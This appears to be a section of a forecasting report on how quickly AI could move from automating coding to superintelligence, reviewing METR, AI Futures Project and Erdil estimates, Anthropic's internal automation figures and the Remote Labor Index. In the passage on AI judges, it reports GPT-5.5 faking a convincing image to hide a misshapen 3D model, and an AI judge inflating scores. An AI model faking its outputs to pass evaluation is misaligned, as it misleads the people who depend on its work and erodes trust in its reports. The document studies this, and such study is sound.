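Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the evidence so far rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With a fixed mix, even instant coding would then let them do only twice as much research, which would need twice as much code, not eight times as much.

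He estimates that AI coding tools alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.8 times as productive. The estimate hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work. If coding is a poor substitute, AI must have made it extremely fast to explain so much code, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up can explain the same amount of code, because researchers have chosen to spend more of their time coding.

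The main weakness is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In a small METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for their tasks when they could use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. If AI doubled the length of the code for each task, and half of the remaining fourfold increase added nothing, the useful increase would be only twofold, which even the strictest bottleneck allows. Kwa acknowledges both problems and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

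His figure also covers only researchers' labour. If computing power for experiments accounts for 45% of research input, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research overall by a factor of only about 1.8. I therefore take Kwa's argument as decent evidence that bottlenecks aren't absolute, but it doesn't measure how weak they are.

### Erdil's case for a slower route

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025) is one of the clearest arguments against relying on AI-accelerated research to bring full automation sooner. His median forecast put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He forecast a date rather than the interval from 20% to full automation, but most of his reasons concern AI's effect on its own development during that interval.

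Erdil thinks researchers' jobs are about as hard to automate as other remote work, because besides producing code and benchmark results, researchers make decisions that are hard to reduce to clear tasks. If he is right, AI won't master research early and then use it to speed up progress everywhere else. He also expects shortages of computing power and real-world data to stop a software-only acceleration. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

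Erdil does expect strong feedback eventually, but through the whole economy. AI would first automate many kinds of work, and the extra output would then pay for more chips, factories and data collection. This feedback would begin too late to much affect the early part of the interval. A forecaster who agrees with him should therefore assume that progress stays close to the pace set by human investment until AI has automated much of the economy.

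Erdil also doubts that AI workers will be cheap and plentiful. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP a second, while he estimates that the world's human brains together perform around 10^25. He expects AI to become slower and more expensive as it takes on longer and more varied tasks. Chan and colleagues, however, calculate that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems.

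Even if Erdil is right about running costs, they are a bigger obstacle to automating the economy than to automating research. Replacing everyone who does remote work would take hundreds of millions of AI workers, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Developers could use their chips for research first, so a chip shortage wouldn't necessarily prevent AI from speeding up its own development.

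His claim that acceleration has to wait for broad automation now looks doubtful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But that is far short of the tenfold speed-up that Erdil thought unlikely, and it doesn't show how soon experiments or difficult research tasks will start to limit the acceleration.

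Erdil has since shortened his forecast. Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, compared with about 2045 for remote work in the earlier essay. If "full automation" includes physical work, the change is larger than five years. Erdil now also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They still disagree about how strong the bottlenecks are, but neither thinks forecasters can safely ignore the possibility of a very short interval.

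## Intervals between milestones in AI research

A forecaster who thinks AI will speed up its own development can also measure the interval by how much of that development AI has taken over. The AI Futures Project does this using named milestones inside a leading AI company instead of percentages of all tasks. A company would probably notice when it no longer needed its programmers, while the point at which AI can do 20% of cognitive work is hard to observe.

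These are the current definitions, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025):

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all of the company's human coders |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace all of its human researchers, including the best |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median |
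| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they surpass the median professional |

TED-AI is the closest of these to Davidson's 100%-AI. The project's working test for it is whether AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

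AC has no such counterpart in Davidson's scheme. If researchers spend half their time coding, as Kwa assumes, AI that replaces every coder can already do at least half of AI research. The interval from AC to TED-AI therefore probably starts well after AI can do 20% of that research, so it should be shorter than an interval that starts at 20%.

### Dividing human-only time by a multiplier

The project published its first estimates in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) started from a superhuman coder, a stronger milestone than AC. This coder had to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder, and the company had to be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its human researchers. SAR had to meet the same speed and number requirements, which its current definition no longer includes.

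For each step between milestones, they estimated how long people would need without help from AI or an increase in training compute. They then estimated how many times faster software research would run with the AI available at the start of the step and at the end. A simulation moved this multiplier from the first value to the second as the work progressed.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Resulting time (median) |
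|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The multiplier rises exponentially, so each equal part of the work raises it by the same proportion. If *H* is the human-only time and the multiplier goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂,

time = *H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) ÷ ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

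For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, this gives

4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

or just under five months. The first of the four human-only years takes two months, because AI makes research only five to seven times as fast at that stage. The last takes less than three weeks. The published figure is a little lower because of the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR, which brings the median human-only time down to about 3.4 years and the result to four months. The same formula reproduces the other two results in the table.

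The three medians add up to about nine months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median for the whole interval at about a year. In their simulation, a superhuman coder in March 2027 leads to ASI in April 2028. The total is longer because the distribution for each step has a long upper tail, and one very slow step delays ASI by more than a fast one could bring it forward. Their 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

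#### Where the human-only years come from

To estimate the four years from coder to researcher, they considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 25% chance that people would only have to build new training environments, which would take about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the environments would also need much more computing power, and another 30% chance that a scientific advance would be missing. They guessed that each of these would take about five years.

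The 19 years to SIAR come from an assumption about diminishing returns, that every doubling of total research effort improves AI researchers by the same proportion. By their estimate, AI matches the company's median researcher after ten years of research at the 2025 pace and the best researcher after 15, so total effort grows 1.5-fold between the two. SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold twice more:

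15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

This estimate is very sensitive to how long the previous step takes. If going from the median researcher to the best takes ten years instead of five, effort doubles between them and the next step takes 60 years.

#### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of five for a superhuman coder is much lower than the speed-up in coding itself, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what the results mean. The gain comes from switching computing power to the most important project, running smaller experiments, catching bugs before they ruin a run and testing more at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates for these effects multiply to 5.8, which they rounded down to five.

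They broke down the effect of a SAR in the same way and got 417. They thought this was too high and relied instead on two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. One estimate starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same computing power. Each experiment then gets a thirtieth of the computing power per unit of the researchers' time. The calculation assumes that this cuts their pace to 22%, leaving a speed-up of about seven. The speed-up then increases because there are 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best, and decreases because they are less diverse.

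The forecasters extrapolated the 22% figure from a poll of six AI safety researchers and adjusted the answer downwards because frontier research uses more computing power. Later multipliers depend on a survey of eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that better judgement about experiments would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median researchers. SIAR is two such jumps above SAR, which raises the multiplier about tenfold (3.25²), from 25 to 250.

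The multipliers are informed guesses, and nearly all of the result depends on them. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only times add up to well over a century. At a constant multiplier of five, the 118 human-only years in the table would take almost 24 years. If the multiplier rose to 25 and then stopped rising, the whole interval would be about five years.

Amdahl's law is the computer science version of the weak-link argument. If nobody can speed up a part that takes 10% of the time, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments, which produces more progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. This answers the strict form of the objection well, but the high multipliers then depend on how much better AI could be at choosing experiments than the best humans. A survey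 about differences between people is weak evidence for that.

Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated 0.55 years from superhuman coder to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR. Only three or four people contributed, but their estimates are two to three times as long as those in the table for the same steps.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a critique of the model behind AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. The critique therefore mainly concerns the start of the interval, though part of it also applies to later steps.

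The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. In one version of the trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is now.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time:

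| Doublings needed | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| No limit | Never | 45 months |

Starting from a time horizon about 1,000 times shorter adds ten doublings, but on the accelerating curve this delays the forecast date by less than a year. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured starting horizon.

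The AI Futures Project still defends an accelerating curve, in which the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles in less and less time. It expects AI eventually to outperform people at coding tasks of any length, and with a constant doubling time the length would always remain finite. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be. In the *AI 2027* model, switching from a constant doubling time to an accelerating curve moves the forecast for a superhuman coder from September 2028 to January 2027.

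titotal also criticised how the model filled in AI's help with research between the present and the superhuman coder. This matters more for the interval, because the *Takeoff Forecast* also relies on a multiplier that rises between two guessed values. The time spent at low multipliers makes up most of each step, so an error at the start has a large effect. If a superhuman coder made research only twice as fast instead of five times, the step to SAR would take almost nine months instead of five, even if the multiplier still reached 25.

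Lifland released a revised model that June, before the critique came out. According to titotal, it addressed some of the objections but left most of them unresolved. The project later found a bug in how the original model filled in the speed-up, and conceded that the model hadn't properly accounted for diminishing returns to research. In the original model, if AI doubled research effort and kept it there, progress would run twice as fast forever.

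### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced the separate human-only times and multipliers with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. It includes growth in computing power, which the *Takeoff Forecast* left out, and treats computing power for experiments as a limit on research.

#### Coding

The simulation first estimates when AI will automate coding. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizon to a guessed threshold for automated coding, then adjusted for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI's own help.

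Coding tasks vary in difficulty, so AI masters them gradually. In the model, the share of coding that is automated follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. One setting controls whether AI masters most tasks at about the same level of compute or a long tail of difficult tasks remains. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, because if it levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would never automate all coding at any finite level of compute.

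A small change in where the curve levels off can have a large effect on the forecast. Suppose AI needs two OOMs of effective compute to go from 50% to 90% of coding tasks. On a curve of this kind, going from 90% to 100% takes another 1.3 OOMs if the curve levels off at 105%, and 2.4 if it levels off at 101%.

A long tail of coding tasks delays AC, but it can also shorten the interval between AC and SAR. AI keeps improving at other parts of research while the last coding tasks remain unautomated, so it has less left to learn when AC arrives. A forecaster who moves AC later for this reason shouldn't automatically move SAR later by the same amount.

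#### Research taste

After AC, the model also tracks research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste lets it learn more from each one.

The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste then improves. Taste matters more at a company short of computing power for experiments, because faster coding helps it less. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

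#### Feedback after SAR

Once AI does all the research, better taste helps it improve its own taste. As with *r*, this has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas if progress is to keep accelerating. The project describes the balance with a ratio, *b*:

*b* = time for one doubling of AI's research speed-up ÷ time for the previous doubling

If *b* is below one, each doubling takes less time than the last. The median settings behind *AI 2027* implied a *b* of about 0.7. With Lifland's median settings, the new model gives a *b* of 1.2 when only taste improves.

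If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months when *b* is 0.7 and six and a half years when it is 1.2. The model's intervals differ less than this because growth in computing power and further improvements in coding also speed up research. The value of *b* varies widely across the simulations, falling below one in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%.

The new model therefore gives a longer interval than *AI 2027* did. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and AI's effect on the wider economy. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and wrote that he trusted the model less for the speed of takeoff than for the dates of the early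 milestones.

#### Why the dates moved later

The new model also moved the start. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The AI Futures Project traced the five years to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
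| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as a limit | 1 year |

The two-year shift in the first row comes from adding diminishing returns and assuming a smaller speed-up along the way, which is partly due to fixing the bug. Most of the shift therefore came from correcting the model rather than from slow progress in AI. This partly vindicates titotal's complaint about the speed-ups, although the new model still includes the accelerating time-horizon trend.

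### The revisions of 2026

During 2026, the forecasts for AC moved back towards the present:

| Forecaster | AC median at the start of 2026 | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project attributed the change mostly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AC would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

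The interval between AC and TED-AI hardly changed in April. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as much as their medians for AC. The method adds an interval to the date of the early milestone, so new evidence about only that milestone should move both dates by the same amount.

#### August

The August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which gave most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up that a company's engineers get from AI. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought AC would correspond to 20. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives May 2028 for AC.

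The forecasts are less precise than their three medians suggest. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The three forecasters agree fairly well on how early AC could arrive but disagree widely on how late.

Some small changes lengthened the interval after AC and others shortened it. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI system with improved algorithms, which makes very short intervals less likely. Lifland made AI's research taste improve slightly faster in the model after early results from a new test. Halstead adjusted the model's output directly. In three-quarters of his cases, he capped the time from AC to TED-AI at ten, five or two years to allow for AI's help with hardware. In a quarter, he set a minimum of six months in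 case the model had missed an unavoidable delay.

The forecasts also became explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can. Someone who expects regulation or a deliberate slowdown has to lengthen both the time until AC and the interval that follows.

Kokotajlo's August forecasts allow a rough comparison with *AI 2027*. His median for AC was November 2027, and he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The two medians are about 13 months apart, compared with about four months from superhuman coder to SAR in the 2025 forecast. Part of the increase comes from the earlier starting point, since AC is easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The difference between two medians also isn't exactly the median interval. Even so, in mid-2026 Kokotajlo expected progress through the AI research milestones to take longer than in the forecast he had published a year earlier,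 although he expected it to start soon.

#### November

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. They now expected SAR, a later milestone than AC, in the year Kokotajlo had expected AC, and well before Lifland's August median for AC.

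This revision moved the dates earlier and also shortened the interval between them. For example, a forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance must expect that if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI will usually follow within months, by the end of that year.

The November forecasts combine several simple extrapolations with the AI Futures Model. For instance, a straight-line extrapolation of research taste reaches SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty. An exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity gains from AI gives mid-2028. Neither extrapolation includes further acceleration from AI.

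Lifland and colleagues used the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Their median date for SAR was February 2027, three months later. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted progress was slower, because the speed-up grew less steeply between May and November than in most of the runs they had first kept.

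Filtering simulations this way affects both the date of the early milestone and the interval after it. The simulations that already show a large speed-up in 2026 tend to be those in which AI helps research most, so they also have short intervals afterwards. That is reasonable if the measured speed-up is real and AI caused it. If some of it has another cause, the forecaster has picked the wrong simulations, and both the date and the interval will reflect that error.

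The observation was also a surprise, since even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When so few of a model's runs match what happened, those runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The case for a SAR in 2027 is stronger than the case for the February date, because simpler methods also point to 2027 or the first half of 2028.

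Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but not its full extent. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he too expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly.

An older method, which stretches a scenario's timeline to match the observed pace of progress, gives a longer interval. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. This method assumes that the second half of the scenario will be off by the same factor as the first, which is doubtful because the second half depends on AI doing research that people did before.

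### Evidence on research taste

When the AI Futures Project built its model, it had less direct evidence for research taste than for any other part. Time horizons and coding speed-ups measure how well AI carries out a plan, but not how well it chooses one. The P-Zero Research test that changed Lifland's estimate in August is meant to measure how well AI chooses a plan.

Lifland and colleagues report that, in its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised the rate at which taste improves in his version of the model from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one from 3.7 times to 4. Halstead saw a reason to expect AC sooner as well, because if human-level taste is nearer than he had thought, human-level coding probably is too.

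The time from AC to SAR depends directly on AI's present level of taste. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI in the December 2025 model reaches the taste of a median researcher at an AI company in about May 2030. In the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept in November, AI had typically reached that level by September 2026. If AI already has good taste when it finishes automating coding, the step to SAR could be very short. The *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that this step would take no time at all.

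But a SAR has to match the best researchers at a leading company across all of their work, and the experts in P-Zero's comparison may not have been that good. Tasks with checkable answers are only part of what researchers do. Setting a direction for a large team can take months to produce results, and choosing well among experiments on a given problem differs from knowing which problem to work on. The early results are a reason to doubt that research taste will hold AI back for decades, but it is less clear that AI already has all the judgement a SAR would need.

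### From AI research to all cognitive work

None of this evidence is very informative about the step from SAR to TED-AI, which a forecast of full automation must also include. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. On that assumption, anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a long interval often reject the assumption, because they think progress beyond AI research depends on collecting data in other fields.

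A SAR might design a better way to train an AI lawyer within days. It would still need examples of good legal work, and it might have to wait months to find out whether a negotiating strategy had worked. Faster AI research helps only if it produces systems that can learn from fewer examples or from simulations. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns progress in AI research itself, so it doesn't settle whether faster research would help in this way.

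Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but not certain. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. The corresponding estimate in the *Takeoff Forecast* was a guess that a superintelligent researcher would need another jump about half as large to extend its abilities to every other field, since much of its skill would carry over.

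This makes the step from SAR to TED-AI the least certain part of the interval. Forecasters can use the project's estimate of a few months if they expect skills to carry over easily. If they expect each field to need its own data, they should add time to collect it, and shouldn't shorten that time just because AI research has sped up.

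## Measuring how fast AI is moving through the interval now

Every model of the interval depends on guesses about work that AI can't do yet. Forecasters can check these guesses against the work it already does. Measuring AI's share of a body of work at two different times gives a rate of change that they can extend towards 100%. METR has also estimated how much progress at one leading company has sped up, which is relevant to how long the remaining automation will take.

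### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. The paper also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, but the research figures come closest to showing where AI is on the scale from 20% to 100% automation.

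A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the tasks on a scale proposed by Epoch AI.

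The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own, with assistance, collaboration and leadership in between. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, which seems to be what "leading" means.

| Claude's role | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collaborating or more | Over 90% |
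| Leading | About 26% |
| Fully autonomous | 0% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

These figures don't directly measure the share of research that AI can readily automate. The 26% is too high because it includes tasks that people still have to supervise, but it also leaves out the work Claude does on tasks where it only collaborates. If AI saves 90% of the human time on the tasks it leads and 50% on the 64% of tasks where it collaborates, it does about 55% of the work. If it saves only 50% on the tasks it leads and 10% on those where it collaborates, it does about 19%. AI research at Anthropic has therefore probably reached or passed the 20% mark, but it is hard to tell by how much.

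New work can also raise the share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If Claude leads 10 of 100 existing tasks and then takes on 20 that nobody would have done before, its share rises from 10% to 25%, although people still do the same 90 tasks.

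### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer to measuring whether AI can replace a worker. In this benchmark, AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

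The best agent initially scored 2.5%. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. These changes reveal abilities that a weaker set-up would hide, but developers can't keep gaining from them at the same rate.

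The index also doesn't show whether automation would save money. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result would cost up to $950, excluding the cost of checking which results are acceptable. At 41.3% and the same budget, the maximum would be about $360. AI could therefore have become cheaper than the freelancers during 2026 even if its price per attempt hadn't changed.

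#### When AI does the judging

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models, for which the human and automated scores were both about 3%, and then applied it to two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated the newer ones by a factor of two to three. It missed faults that an evaluator can find only by opening and inspecting the files. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was misshapen.

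This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 26%, which is also based on Claude's ratings. Judging who led a task differs from judging whether a design is good enough to sell, so the same error may not occur. But an error that grows with newer models would exaggerate the trend as well as the level.

#### The wider economy

Neither series covers the whole economy. The test by Mertens and colleagues is still the broadest, but its 60% success rate on text-based job tasks combines results from older and newer models, so it understates what the best current model can do. Anthropic also publishes success rates for the work tasks people bring to Claude, but people tend to bring tasks they expect it to complete. A forecaster using Davidson's interval would need a trend in the share of all cognitive work that AI can do, and neither source provides one.

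### Extending the trends to 100%

The simplest extrapolation is a straight line. Claude's leading share rose by 25 percentage points in six months, taking the February figure as 1%. The remaining 74 points take

74 ÷ (25 ÷ 6) ≈ 18 months

which gives February 2028.

Extrapolating in a straight line means assuming that AI masters equal amounts of work in equal times. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard, AI's share of the work follows an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is the logistic curve, on which the odds (the share AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by the same factor each year.

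Claude's odds rose from 1/99 to 26/74, about 35-fold in six months or 1.81-fold a month. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, or 282 times the August level, so

months to reach 99% = ln 282 ÷ ln 1.81 ≈ 9.5

The same method works for the Remote Labor Index, whose odds grew about 1.29-fold a month between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Share reached | Claude leading, straight line | Claude leading, logistic | Remote Labor Index, straight line | Remote Labor Index, logistic |
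|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2027 | October 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| 90% | November 2027 | January 2027 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| 99% | January 2028 | May 2027 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| 99.9% | February 2028 | September 2027 | June 2028 | March 2029 |

The logistic brings the dates for Anthropic's research forward because 26% lies just before the steepest part of the curve. For the Remote Labor Index, the two curves reach 99% in the same month by coincidence. The logistic reaches 90% first but then slows so much that it reaches 99.9% nine months after the straight line.

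The Remote Labor Index has an intermediate measurement that allows a rough test of the curves. Eight months after launch, the logistic gives 16%, close to the actual 15.8%, while the straight line gives 26%. This is good evidence against a straight line so far, but much weaker evidence that growth will slow near 100% as the logistic predicts, because a simple exponential gives 14% at eight months and fits almost as well.

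Anthropic's next figures should make it easier to tell which fits better, the logistic curve or the straight line. By early December 2026, Claude should lead about 76% of the research if its share follows the curve, but only about 41% if it follows the line.

#### How the inputs move the date

The starting figures are small, so small errors in them can change the projected date. Claude's February share was less than 1%. If it was 0.5%, the odds grew faster and the logistic curve reaches 99% in April 2027 instead of May. An error in the August figure matters more. If AI ratings inflated it by a factor of 2.5, as they did for some models on freelance projects, the true share was about 10% and the curve reaches 99% in January 2028.

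The Remote Labor Index has a similar weakness, because the first agent's score of 2.5% represents six of 240 projects. If that agent had succeeded on 12, the projected date for reaching 99% would move from June to December 2028. The latest score also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. The best score from any other model in Anthropic's November table was about 21%, and a logistic curve through that figure reaches 99% in August 2029.

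The estimate also depends on which score counts as full automation. On the logistic curve for Anthropic's research, going from 99% to 99.9% takes four months, nearly half as long as going from 26% to 99%. Scores on a set of 240 projects can't distinguish these endpoints well, since each project counts for 0.4%. Even AI as good as the professionals would probably never score 99%, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the professional's version. The score could therefore stay well below 100% after AI had become a full substitute for freelancers.

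For Anthropic's research, the endpoint also depends on the level of automation. A human still supervises the work that Claude leads, and the fully autonomous share is zero, so that share has no growth rate to extend. A forecaster has to assume that full autonomy will follow Claude-led work after some delay.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated Anthropic's levels, and Lifland and colleagues report that this gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in late 2027, without counting any further speed-up from automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who forecasts that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's first date is close to the logistic's May 2027. His forecast is least certain for the half-year after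 that, because nobody has yet measured any fully autonomous work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The share of tasks automated shows roughly how far AI has come, but not how quickly it will automate the rest. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied internal test results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

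METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It tentatively guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

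The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

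The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The lower figure for the whole industry could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, so that some of the apparent acceleration is only scores catching up with ability. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

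Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question. Comparable data from other companies would help, but as Kaplan notes, AI companies rarely share even their pretraining loss.

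The assessment deserves more weight than a company's own claims because METR chose the conclusions and could disclose when they depended on hidden data. However, the public part supports the claim that progress is faster than before much better than it supports the figure of two or the 80%.

#### A dated early milestone

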